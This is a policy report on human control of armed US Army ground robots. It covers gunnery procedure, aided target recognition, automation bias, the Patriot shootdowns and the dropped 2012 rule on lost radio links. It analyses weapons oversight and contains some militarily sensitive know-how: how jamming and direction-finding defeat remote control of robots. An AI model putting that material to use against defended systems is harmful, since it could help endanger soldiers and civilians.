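Under this procedure, the commander could authorize fire but could not turn the gun, while the gunner could fire but was supposed to wait for the commander's authorization. A properly working gun would fire on a farmer's truck only if both people mistook it for a target or the gunner fired without authorization.

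Most of the drill came from the Army's manuals for crewed vehicles, which teach crews to detect, identify, decide, engage and assess. Each engagement begins with a fire command. The crew needs a subsequent command to continue against the same target and a supplemental command to move to a different one, so permission to shoot one target does not carry over to the next. Because the Army had no gunnery standards for a crew working with a robot, evaluators used the standards for remote weapon stations on crewed vehicles, which required the commander to authorize fire.

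The equipment was less reliable than the drill. The gun sometimes jumped upward when the gunner switched it to fire. In one live run it jumped three times in the middle of a trigger pull and also fired at too high an angle, and the crew had to cease fire. Twice the gunner had no control of the weapon before an engagement. In a live run by the marines, the gun kept firing after the gunner released the safety switch. Schaefer and colleagues list this among the technical errors without giving a cause. It was the most worrying error, because a careful decision to open fire is worth much less if the gunner cannot be sure of stopping. Crew members reported, with reason, that they felt unsafe with the weapon.

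One fault arose because crews disarmed the gun after every target, even between two targets in the same engagement. This was a good habit, but the developers had not expected it. If a gunner disarmed the weapon and then took hold of the controls to move it, the mount went into a surveillance mode that raised the barrel but left the camera where it was. The mode worked as designed, but switching in and out of it made the gun and the picture jump. The engineers turned the mode off on the real vehicle.

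On the commander's screen, marking a target as friendly or hostile took several menus and button presses. The list of threats also changed order during an engagement, and commanders asked for a way to keep it fixed. Nobody reported shooting at the wrong target because of this, but a commander in a hurry could authorize fire on the wrong target if the list had just changed.

Crews also had difficulty hitting targets. In live fire, they met the standard in 11 of the 22 engagements in which they fired, and in six others they did not fire. In dry runs without ammunition, they met it in 44 of 56. The comparison favors the dry runs, because there the commander judged whether an imaginary shot had hit. But shooting should have been easier in live fire, because the robot's wheels were chocked. An Army safety memo did not allow it to shoot on the move.

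In October 2018, a person controlled the gun from start to finish, partly because ARES was running only in the training simulator. Without it, the crews had to do all the aiming by hand. They had found ARES "incredibly helpful" in the simulator and asked for it on the real vehicle, where a technical fault would have made the gun point at the wrong height. The engineers expected to have it working at the next event.

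### The robotic combat vehicles

The Army put the operators of its robotic combat vehicles in two Bradleys, armored troop carriers that engineers had gutted and rebuilt as control vehicles called Mission Enabling Technologies Demonstrators. The engineers also turned four refurbished M113s into robots, Jeff Langhout, director of the Army's ground vehicle center, said in comments carried by Fox News. A platoon from the 4th Infantry Division tried the vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, between June and August 2020. According to *U.S. Army GVSC and NGCV CFT conducting Robotic Combat Vehicle Soldier Operational* (Derryberry, 2020), the Army wanted to learn whether robots would make ground units more lethal.

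Each control vehicle held six soldiers, who worked at touchscreen crew stations and had cameras covering every direction. The vehicle also had its own remotely operated turret with a 25 mm gun. Lacdan (2020), in *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, reported that two soldiers operated each robot. With two robots to a control vehicle, that would leave two soldiers to drive and command the Bradley. Lacdan does not say how each robot's crew divided the work, but presumably one drove and the other shot, as on Wingman. Sergeant Scott Conklin, one of the operators, said that two people could handle the workload but that the frenetic pace of working with the all-round cameras made it challenging.

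Brigadier General Richard Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, called the robots' ability to spot enemies "exceptional" but was less satisfied with their precision. He told Janes, a defense publication, that the target recognition software worked while a robot stood still, but that the Army still had to work out how to use it on the move and how to pass its findings to the gunner. His remark shows that a person, rather than the software, directly controlled the gun. The gun mounts also needed work because they were not stable enough on rough ground.

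The next robots were purpose-built prototypes with heavier weapons.

| Robot | Built by | Weapons | Early live fire | Who operated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M113 surrogate | Army engineers, from old carriers | 7.62 mm machine gun | Fort Carson, summer 2020 | Soldiers, two to a robot |
| Light prototype | QinetiQ and Pratt Miller | Remote weapon station, Javelin anti-tank missile | By mid-June 2021 | Not reported |
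| Medium prototype | Textron, Howe & Howe and FLIR | 30 mm XM813 cannon, M240 machine gun | Fort Dix, New Jersey, 30 June 2021 | Engineers, with contractors as gunners |

Roque's *Live-fire testing with US Army robotic combat vehicles begins* describes the Javelin launch from the light prototype. According to Roque's *US Army conducts first RCV-M live-fire testing*, the medium prototype combined a Kongsberg turret with a newer version of the Ripsaw, the vehicle from the 2013 gunnery test. The Army wanted the medium robot to defeat light and medium armor, which the machine guns at Fort Carson could not reliably do. Cristian Bara, an Army test engineer, said his team had never before put a gun of that caliber on a completely uncrewed robot.

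The gunners at Fort Dix were employees of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, not soldiers, and government staff served as officer in charge of the range and as safety officer, according to Smythe (2021), in *DEVCOM Engineers test RCV-M at Fort Dix*. The crew operated the gun from inside a control vehicle, using "a mixture of touchscreen panels and physical controls". The engineers measured how the cannon shook the vehicle and how widely its rounds scattered, and they checked that messages between the two vehicles arrived properly. These were sensible first tests, but they reveal little about how a platoon would decide what to shoot.

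The weapon station on one of these robots sent video by radio to the crew's screens, and the gunner's command to fire went back the same way. Kongsberg, whose weapon stations the Army chose for both prototypes, said in a statement quoted by Fox News that it had demonstrated secure radio transmission of video, fire-control data and command signals from the weapon station and the missile. In a crewed tank the trigger is a few feet from the gun, but a fire command sent by radio could arrive late or not at all.

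Neither Lacdan nor Smythe describes the steps between seeing a target and firing at it. Accounts of Wingman describe a separate arming switch, safety and trigger, and the commander's authorization before the gunner fired. The RCV probably had a similar process, since its turrets came from the same general family of remote weapon stations and its crews learned the same gunnery, but the Army's public accounts of the 2020 and 2021 tests do not establish this.

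The missile made the moment of launch more important. A machine gunner can stop after any burst, but the Javelin is a fire-and-forget missile.

Soldiers on foot or even aircraft crews might control the robots, instead of someone in a nearby Bradley, Coffman, by then a major general, told The National Interest in an interview carried by the military news site Warrior Maven. He also planned to combine the four light prototypes, the four medium ones and the four old surrogates into a company for a larger experiment. It would have been fairly easy to find out who had authorized a shot from an M113 at Fort Carson, but it would be harder with twelve robots and control that could pass from a vehicle to an aircraft, unless the system recorded each handover.

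### What Army leaders said about the decision to fire

Army leaders often promised human control of these robots, but they mostly described it as an intention. The Army was developing a system for commanding several robots at once, with which it "aims to have humans in control and making decisions on the battlefield" (Lafontaine, 2019, *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams*). This aim was not a binding requirement, and a commander who decided where to send the robots but let software choose their targets would still be making decisions on the battlefield.

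Coffman was more direct after the Fort Carson tests. "We don't want the machine deciding," he said, as Lacdan reported. This too was a statement of intention, though a clear one. His call for "very specific rules of what that machine will and will not do" was not itself a requirement. He added, "The humans are in charge." This was a fair description of Fort Carson, where two soldiers operated each robot, but he was talking about the vehicle as a whole and did not mention the gun.

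Warrior Maven's article on the 2021 live fire says that humans "of course" keep authority over lethal force, but this is the journalist's statement, not an official's. In the same article, Coffman explains that software such as aided target recognition lets robots find, identify and acquire targets themselves, though they still benefit a lot from having people in command. He stops short of saying that a person must authorize fire.

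A published requirement that a person authorize fire is harder to find. The draft requirements for the light RCV that Defense Daily reported were about driving. In April 2023 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether the Army planned "fully autonomous RCV variants", an odd question if a well-known requirement had ruled them out. Its January 2025 report no longer listed the question. In that report and another in May, after the Army halted development, the Service wrote that the Army hoped RCVs might one day "operate in a more autonomous mode", and it mentioned no rule that a person must authorize their fire. These are short summaries for Congress, mainly about cost and purchasing, and the Army's full requirements may well have contained such a rule. As far as the public record shows, though, human control of the RCV's weapons depended on how engineers had built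 the prototypes and on what a general had said.

The Army had a strong reason to change Wingman's design, in which one person authorized the shot and another fired it. Colonel Scott Shaw said in 2024 that the service "absolutely" wanted soldiers to control several robots, in the air and on the ground, from the same device, according to Lacdan. A soldier running several robots alone would have to do both jobs for each one. The Army could keep the second check by having a leader elsewhere approve each target, but this would take time, and Wingman crews complained that most firefights are over in ten seconds.

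### Armed robots since the 2025 cutback

The Army kept testing armed ground robots after it stopped developing the RCV, and some of the new ones do not carry guns. In early 2026, an uncrewed vehicle with software from Overland AI, which makes self-driving systems for military vehicles, fired an explosive charge from a trailer to clear a path through an obstacle (The Washington Times, 2026). Stephanie Bonk, the company's president, said that it was training soldiers directly and "building the trust required for operational use". In that statement, she did not specify who sets off the charge. Authorization is simpler here than at the roadside because an obstacle does not move and nobody has to tell it from a farmer's truck, but someone must still make sure that no people are near it.

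Soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried uncrewed systems for the same kind of work in August 2026, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). The headline's "autonomous weapons" is a looser term than the directive's.

Other tests involve more robots per soldier. Trevithick (2026), in *Bradley Fighting Vehicle Lugging Load Of Swarming Ground Drones Is A Sign*, reports that the Army has been testing a Bradley that carries a load of small ground robots, which it could release to scout or attack. At Fort Carson, a Bradley needed four soldiers to operate two robots. At that ratio, a Bradley could not carry enough soldiers to operate a swarm. Either a few soldiers would have to approve attacks by many robots, or software would have to select some of the targets, which would make the robots autonomous weapons and require senior review.

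In November 2026 the Army held a live-fire demonstration in Germany that combined armed ground vehicles with coordinated drone strikes and existing missile systems. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Army was comparing options for future units.

The clearest recent statement about authorization comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, not the Army. In mid-October 2026, four ground robots worked as a team to detect, track and engage simulated enemies at Fort Knox, an Army post in Kentucky. A human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. This describes one DARPA experiment and does not commit the Army to anything, and a mistaken approval would not have endangered anyone.

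"Approve" also suggests less direct control than the verbs in the Wingman report, in which the gunner aimed at a target and pulled a trigger after a commander authorized the shot. An operator who approves an engagement may be agreeing to a target that software found and letting the robot fire, much as the Navy planned in 2017.

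## Is the soldier still deciding when software finds the targets?

Under Directive 3000.09, a soldier who approves a target that software found is still selecting it. But the soldier can choose only from the objects the software has put on the screen. Experiments on how people handle machine advice give little reason to be confident that the soldier will catch the software's mistakes.

### How aided target recognition works

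Aided target recognition is software that searches the images from a vehicle's sensors and shows a soldier possible targets. Most designs follow roughly the same sequence of steps.

A camera feeds thermal or daylight pictures to a computer on the vehicle. A neural network trained on many labeled pictures picks out patches that may contain a vehicle or a person (detection). It gives each patch a label, such as "pickup" or "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 (classification). The software discards anything scoring below a set threshold and ranks the rest by score, distance or likely danger. It then marks them on the gunner's screen with "little red digital boxes" (Defense One, *US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, 2019). The gunner looks at a box, zooms in if there is time, and accepts or ignores it.

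The threshold can affect which targets the gunner considers, and an engineer may have chosen it months earlier for a different landscape. A low threshold fills the screen with boxes around tractors and warm rocks, while a high one reduces this clutter but leaves some real targets unmarked. A hurried gunner may never look at a truck that has no box.

The score is also easy to misread. If a network gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.9, about 90 of the labels should be right, but networks often give scores that are too high. Army-funded researchers have tried to correct this by training networks to give high scores only when their labels are likely to be right, according to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*. Training data can also cause errors. BAE Systems trains its recognition software for the Army's Bradley vehicles partly on synthetic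 pictures from a simulator, Breaking Defense reports. This is a cheap way to show a network thousands of tanks, but the pictures may lack the mud and branches found on real ones.

Even a correct label isn't enough to decide whether to shoot. "Pickup with a heavy gun" describes only what the truck looks like, and it might belong to an allied militia. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, discusses future systems that would go further and label something as a threat or not, with an estimate of the software's uncertainty. The label "threat" would come much closer to making the soldier's decision than the label "pickup", but the directive would treat the two alike as long as the soldier selected the target.

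### How much the directive leaves to software

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may do everything in that sequence up to the soldier's choice, and may then time the shot. The directive sets no minimum time for the choice, so a gunner who taps the box half a second after it appears has selected a target just as much as one who studies the pickup for a minute first. A tester could object that the half-second tap was not "appropriate" judgment, but would have no numerical standard to cite.

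Letting software time the shot adds a delay between the gunner's decision and the firing. Suppose the gunner accepts the pickup as a target, and while the software waits for a clear line of fire, the men in the truck climb out with their hands up. The definition does not require the gunner's selection to expire, although the commander's limits on time and area still apply. The engineers who planned the Wingman robot's tracking software meant approvals to lapse when it lost the target. That would not help here, because the software could keep tracking the truck without detecting the surrender. Somebody therefore has to keep watching and be able to cancel the shot.

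### ATLAS and the "killing machines" of 2019

In February 2019, the Army asked companies and academics for white papers on an Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, which would combine sensors, processing and fire control in a weapon system. Inside Defense reported that the Army wanted computer vision and machine learning for ground combat vehicles and would hold an industry event at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 12 and 13 March. In its notice, the Army sought the ability to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand.

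Quartz, a business news site, broke the story on 26 February. Rohrlich (2019), in *US Army Developing AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, quoted a leading AI researcher who called the project a significant step towards lethal autonomous weapons. The blunter headline that spread was "The US Army Wants to Turn Tanks Into AI-Powered Killing Machines."

Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) blamed much of the uproar over the Army's notice on military jargon. The services call almost anything that makes a weapon more effective "lethality", including a better infrared sight, and "engagement" can mean having tea with a tribal elder. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, was appalled by the notice and said its wording was essentially the UN definition of lethal autonomy. The Army seems to have wanted only to make gunners faster, but Russell's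 reading was fair, because "engage targets" in a notice about fire control would normally mean shooting at them.

The Pentagon saw the problem before Quartz did. Within hours of the notice going online, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was contacting the Army to head off what he feared would be a "firestorm". An Army official told Defense One that the defense secretary's office had "suggested" changes. The Army then added a paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed in full. It made three points:

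- Autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, on crewed and uncrewed platforms, "remain subject to the guidelines" in Directive 3000.09.
- Nothing in the notice represented a change in policy on autonomy in weapons.
- The Army would evaluate all uses of machine learning in the program for consistency with the department's legal and ethical standards.

Gizmodo noted that the Army kept the original wording, so the notice still asked for a system to engage targets. The military had changed only the program's description, although Defense One's headline said it was changing the program itself.

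The new paragraph, like the directive it cited, also did not say that a soldier would approve each shot, though many readers probably thought it did. A Pentagon spokeswoman advised Breaking Defense not to call the department's requirements "human in the loop," while Defense One wrote that the directive gave humans a veto over armed robots.

The Army told Breaking Defense that a soldier would have to throw a switch before ATLAS could fire, but this described a design that could change. Russell answered that even a mechanical firing system can be made to work on its own. He also warned that "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could turn soldiers into button-pushers.

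Scharre, the former Pentagon official, was more relaxed. He compared ATLAS to the blind-spot monitor in a car and said that it would reduce the chance of missing a target. The comparison works for missed targets, but a false alarm is more dangerous in a gunsight, where it could encourage a soldier to shoot, than in a car, where it delays a lane change by a few seconds.

The Army later renamed the project the Advanced Targeting and Lethality *Aided* System, which kept the acronym but removed "Automated", the word that had drawn objections. The project's goal stayed the same. *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, an Army video, describes software that automates manual tasks so that crews can engage three targets in the time it usually takes to engage one. *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, published by The National Interest, reports that soldiers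 tested the renamed system. There is no clear public sign that the Army ever fielded ATLAS under that name, but the idea survives in BAE's software for the Bradley, which does much the same job.

### Why good software can produce mostly false cues

A simple calculation shows what the gunner is up against. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any Army system.

Suppose a robot's cameras pass over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The software detects 90% of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else.

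| | Real targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects seen | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Software shows a cue | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Software shows nothing | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

The software has classified about 95% of the objects correctly, but only 9 of its 59 cues, or about 15%, point to real targets. Harmless objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

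The same software's cues would be correct much more often in a tank battle. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were targets, it would show 90 true cues and 45 false ones. A test range with many targets can therefore make a system look far more trustworthy than it will be on a country road.

Suppose the gunner accepts every true cue and rejects nine out of ten false ones. The gunner then approves nine true cues and about five false ones, so more than a third of the approved targets are wrong. To approve only one false cue, the gunner would have to reject 49 of the 50, after learning from experience that the next cue is probably another tractor.

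A soldier supervising several robots has more cues to check. If each robot passes 1,000 objects an hour and each cue takes ten seconds to check, checking one robot's cues takes about 10 minutes of the soldier's hour, and checking four robots' cues takes 39. The soldier also has to drive or supervise all four, talk on the radio and notice the one target in ten that the software misses. The cues will also tend to bunch up when the robots enter a village, where a mistake would do the most harm.

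Engineers can cut the false alarms by raising the threshold. With a 1% false alarm rate and the same detection rate, the 59 cues would fall to about 19, roughly half of them real. In practice, a higher threshold usually makes the software miss more real targets, and an Army that fears ambush may not accept that.

### What people do with imperfect cues

The closest experiment to an armed robot's control station is reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008). In it, 24 university students each worked as both gunner and robot operator at a simulated tank station. In each 15-minute run, the tank passed ten enemies and ten civilians. Participants had to engage the enemies and report the civilians, while also finding targets through a robot's camera and answering questions every 33 seconds. Aided target recognition showed them the direction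 of possible enemies, but never of civilians, through an icon on the screen and a belt of vibrators.

Both versions of the cueing were 60% reliable. One group's cues pointed to all ten enemies but also gave eight false alarms, while the other group's cues gave no false alarms but missed eight of the ten enemies. The robot task also varied, with participants watching video from a self-driving robot, checking still images that it took, or driving it with a joystick.

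| Robot task | Enemies found, many false alarms | Enemies found, many misses | Civilians found, many false alarms | Civilians found, many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching video | 78% | 61% | 33% | 58% |
| Checking images | 55% | 53% | 44% | 47% |
| Driving by joystick | 64% | 50% | 32% | 41% |

Participants in the false-alarm group had a cue for every enemy but still missed between a fifth and nearly half of the enemies. Many had apparently stopped following the cues, though they had much less reason to stop than the gunner in the illustrative example, because more than half of their cues were true. Participants in the other group found more enemies than the software showed them, so they must have been searching on their own.

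The robot took participants' attention away from the gun. They found significantly more enemies when they only had to watch the robot's video than in the other two conditions, and they rated their workload at 61 when watching and 78 when driving. In five of the six conditions, they found fewer than half of the civilians.

People who had rated themselves as good at controlling their attention tended to disregard the cues with many false alarms, while those who had rated themselves as poor at it followed them and did well. With the other kind of cue, the second group relied on the software too much and missed enemies that it had not shown them. This over-reliance seemed to grow as the robot task got harder, though the sample was too small to confirm it. The two groups reported about the same trust in the software, so a commander who asked gunners whether they trusted it would have learned very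 little about which of them relied on it.

An earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence bears more directly on the farmer's truck. With fully reliable cues, participants found more enemies and did better at their other tasks. But they spotted significantly fewer of the civilians, whom the software did not mark, because good cueing made it easier to stop looking at everything else.

None of this shows how often a real gunner would shoot the wrong target. The participants were students, and the 2008 experiment measured which targets they found but did not count mistaken shots. It is good evidence about divided attention but only indirect evidence about approving fire.

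Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested the approval step in a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images flash briefly, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgment in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was deliberately hard, but a robot's camera often provides similarly brief, hard-to-judge views.

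Experience with AI may help. In a 2024 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. This should be of some concern to an army, since a short course on a new targeting system is likely to give soldiers only a little knowledge.

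### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-known military cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a US Army Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

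Requiring a soldier's approval did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down. The crew that fired had little to judge by except the software's own classification, so their decision was quick but added very little checking. They did what they had been trained to do, so laziness does not explain the mistake.

The imbalance between friendly aircraft and incoming missiles made things worse. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that the aircraft had outnumbered the missiles by thousands to one. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, with matching changes to software, displays and training.

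A robot's gunner can look at a picture of the truck, whereas the Patriot crew saw a symbol on a radar scope. This is an important advantage, but only if the picture is clear enough and the gunner has time to look at it.

### The September 2026 hearing

Witnesses raised the same worry at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI now does more to identify and recommend targets and leaves people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists two witnesses from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch and three from research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon. The commission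 is a House body that does not write defense law. The hearing is better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how Army crews behave.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that software meant to support decisions can degrade the human judgment needed to comply with the law. It adds that a military that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The second argument is the stronger one for ground robots, because an Army office that buys software to make a gunner three times faster has chosen to give the gunner less time to check each target.

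In the European paper *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) write that human oversight in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran nominally meets a human-in-the-loop requirement, but that automation bias, incentives and the opacity of the systems undermine that oversight. They cover AI in military workflows, including large language models. Their conclusion does not transfer directly to a gunner watching live video, whose job differs from checking a machine's list of targets at a desk, but the gunner probably has the same incentive to keep up with the machine.

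In July, three House members proposed a partial remedy, a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It is unclear what would count as such a source for an armed robot. A gunner who looks at the raw video might count, and could catch a wrong label, but a plywood tank would look real to both the gunner and the software. A scout on a nearby hill would be a better check but would take longer.

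### The case for the software

People also make terrible mistakes without software. A gunner who has been awake for 30 hours may miss what is on the screen, and a frightened one may see weapons that aren't there. The Army wants aided target recognition to reduce soldiers' fatigue and allow faster, more accurate decisions, according to its *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for urgent attention to autonomous weapons in ground combat but also accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

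The Pentagon's favorite example is Maven, a program that began by using AI to search drone video. Stanley (2026), in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, said that AI can sift large datasets faster than an analyst alone and often more accurately. He also described analysts turning between eight disconnected screens, and said that the best computer vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". Although an analysts' office is a much easier setting than a moving Bradley, his point about workflow is right, and it applies to Wingman, whose commanders had to work with a list of threats that kept changing order.

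The experiments support part of this case. Reliable cues helped people find enemies, and even cues with many false alarms helped participants who struggled to divide their attention. But to show that software also protects civilians, researchers would need to count wrongful shots with and without it, under fatigue and fear, and the published work on robots' gunners has not done that.

Interface design can, in principle, reduce over-reliance. Chen and Terrence recommended telling operators what the automation can and cannot do, so that their trust matches its performance, and putting visual cues in the scene for people who find spatial tasks hard. Gardony, Okano and colleagues warn that the look and delivery of a cue may affect decisions as well as detection, in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*. Army researchers have also had soldiers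 test new displays for the control interface of the Army's next combat vehicles, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020).

The Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system, but it could also train robot crews to doubt their targeting software, for instance by slipping false cues into every exercise and telling gunners afterwards which ones they had accepted.

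Another advantage of a ground robot, which the debate tends to overlook, is that nobody is inside it. A tank crew that hesitates over whether a truck is hostile may die, while a gunner in a control vehicle risks losing only the robot. The gunner can therefore often take a second look when a tank crew could not, although waiting can endanger any nearby soldiers who depend on the robot.

### How much the soldier's approval is worth

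A gunner with one robot, a clear picture and time to look makes a real decision when accepting or rejecting the software's cues, probably a better-informed one than a tired gunner would make alone. The evidence gives no good reason to think that this gunner simply approves whatever the software suggests.

The evidence gives much less support to the Army's preferred arrangement, in which one soldier runs several robots. People found fewer targets when operating the robot took more effort, and they often deferred to bad advice when they were unsure. A soldier with four robots and ten seconds for each cue would have both problems. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous, but the soldier would catch fewer mistakes when approving fire.

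The Army could test crews on a course with farmers' trucks and false cues, first with one robot per soldier and then with four, and count how many wrong targets they approved each time. The directive already calls for realistic testing, and the results would be better evidence about human control than any general's assurance. No such figure seems to be public for any armed Army robot.

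## What must an armed robot do when its radio link fails?

Current policy has no specific rule for a robot that loses contact with its operator. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had one, but the 2023 version omits it. Both versions require senior review of a robot designed to pick new targets after losing its link, and neither bans it. The deletion matters more for a robot that is not meant to choose its own targets but whose software might do so anyway.

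### Why remote fire depends on the link

Uncompressed high-definition video from a robot's gun takes about 1.5 gigabits per second at 30 frames a second. That is far more than a battlefield radio can normally carry, so the robot has to compress the picture heavily. Compression removes fine detail, which the gunner may need to tell a heavy gun in the bed of a pickup from a load of pipes. Commands to turn or fire the gun need far less data and can get through on a link too weak for video, so a gunner may still be able to fire after the picture has frozen.

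Terrain blocks radio signals more on the ground than in the air. On perfectly smooth ground, two antennas three meters high would have radio line of sight out to about 14 kilometers, while a drone at 300 meters would have it to either antenna from nearly 80 kilometers. Hills, buildings and trees shorten the range on real ground. At Fort Carson in 2020, soldiers controlled the Army's robots from up to 2,000 meters away but struggled to do so at that distance in dense forest, Lacdan reported. The Army planned to use a new "radio tether" to increase the range in the next tests, at Fort Hood, Texas.

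Two kilometers was more than twice the half-mile that the maker of SWORDS described in 2005, but it is still within range of a tank's main gun, so the crew of the control vehicle was not necessarily safe. The figure comes from converted M113s with the radios of the time, and Lacdan does not mention jamming, which would have shortened the distance.

A jammer drowns out the wanted signal at the receiver. Suppose a robot is 2,000 meters from its control vehicle and 500 meters from an enemy jammer with the same power and kind of antenna as the vehicle. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the jamming reaches the robot 16 times stronger than the soldier's commands. Near the ground, signals usually fade faster, widening the gap. Radios can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies, and short commands are easier to protect than video. But the robot is usually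 closer to the enemy than the control vehicle is, so its receiver may fail first, and the soldier would then still receive live video but be unable to control the gun.

Delay spoils the gunner's aim even when nobody is jamming.

Suppose a pickup crosses the gunner's view at 30 km/h, or about 8.3 meters per second. If the video and the returning command together take half a second (an assumed figure, not an Army measurement), the truck moves about 4.2 meters in that time. A gunner who aims at the middle of the truck on the screen will shoot behind its tailgate.

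Tracking software on the robot can correct the aim, as the engineers behind the Wingman robot planned, but it can't give the gunner newer information. If the driver of a targeted vehicle jumps out with his hands up, the gunner sees it late, and the order to stop reaches the robot later still. If those delays total half a second, a gun firing 600 rounds a minute fires five rounds in that time, and more while the gunner reacts.

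Radio signals also reveal the transmitter's position. An enemy who takes a bearing on a signal from two places can find the transmitter where the bearings cross. The robot's constant video transmission exposes only the robot, which the Army may be prepared to lose, but the command signals expose a vehicle with people in it. A commander might order radio silence to protect them, so a robot can lose its link through a decision by its own side as well as because of a hill or a jammer.

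### What a robot can do without its operator

Engineers have to decide in advance what a robot will do when it loses its radio link, because nobody can instruct it once the link is gone. It might halt, or drive back to the last place where it had a signal. Directive 3000.09 has little to do with how the robot moves. There are three broad possibilities for the weapon.

The robot can stop firing and wait. This is the safest choice for people near the road, but it lets an enemy easily disarm the robot by jamming the link. If the trigger sends one message to start firing and another to stop, a jammer that blocks the second message leaves the gun firing. In a better design, the control vehicle repeats the fire command many times a second, and the gun stops as soon as it no longer receives them. The radio may have had nothing to do with the Wingman gun that kept firing in 2018, but a robot needs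 a way to stop that does not depend on receiving a message.

A robot that loses its radio link can finish engaging a target that a soldier has already selected. Some flying weapons already do this. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. The drone's final dive is short, so the operator's decision is still recent when it hits. A ground robot might follow a pickup truck carrying gunmen for an hour, and by then they could have handed it over to a civilian.

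A robot that loses its link can also select new targets for itself. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces reportedly used against supply convoys and retreating fighters while it had no data connection to its operators. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strike missions.

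The Army robots at Fort Benning and Fort Carson could probably only stop if their radio link failed, judging by how the crews operated the guns. The guns fired when a gunner in another vehicle pulled a trigger, and neither test had working software that could select a target and fire by itself. Lacdan's account of Fort Carson gives the control distance but not what the robots were programmed to do beyond it.

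The targeting software planned for Wingman would have fired by itself once an operator approved, so a robot that lost its radio link after approval could have finished the engagement alone. The approval was to lapse if the software lost track of the target, but a robot can keep tracking a truck without a radio link. The engineers would have needed a separate rule for that case. Brigadier General Coffman, who told reporters in 2020, "We don't want a fully autonomous vehicle," also wanted "very specific rules" for what the machine would do, and its behavior after losing the link is an obvious subject for one.

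### The rule in the 2012 directive

The Pentagon once had a rule for armed robots that lose their radio link. Paragraph 4.c.(1) of the Department of Defense's 2012 directive let the services use semi-autonomous weapons without senior review. But if the weapon was on an unmanned platform, the Army had to design it so that, with "degraded or lost communications", it would not select and engage any target or target group that an "authorized human operator" had not already selected.

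The rule applied whether the link was poor or had failed completely, whatever the cause. It still allowed the robot to fire on a target that an operator had already selected. It did not cover crewed vehicles, presumably because a crew can take over the gun when the radio fails.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive omits that sentence. The corresponding paragraph, now numbered 1.2.d.(1), exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review without mentioning communications, and no other paragraph contains the rule. The closest text is in the glossary, which lists jamming and "communications degradation" among possible causes of failure.

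Officials described the revision as modest. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, quotes one who called it "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Neither remark explains why the sentence was removed.

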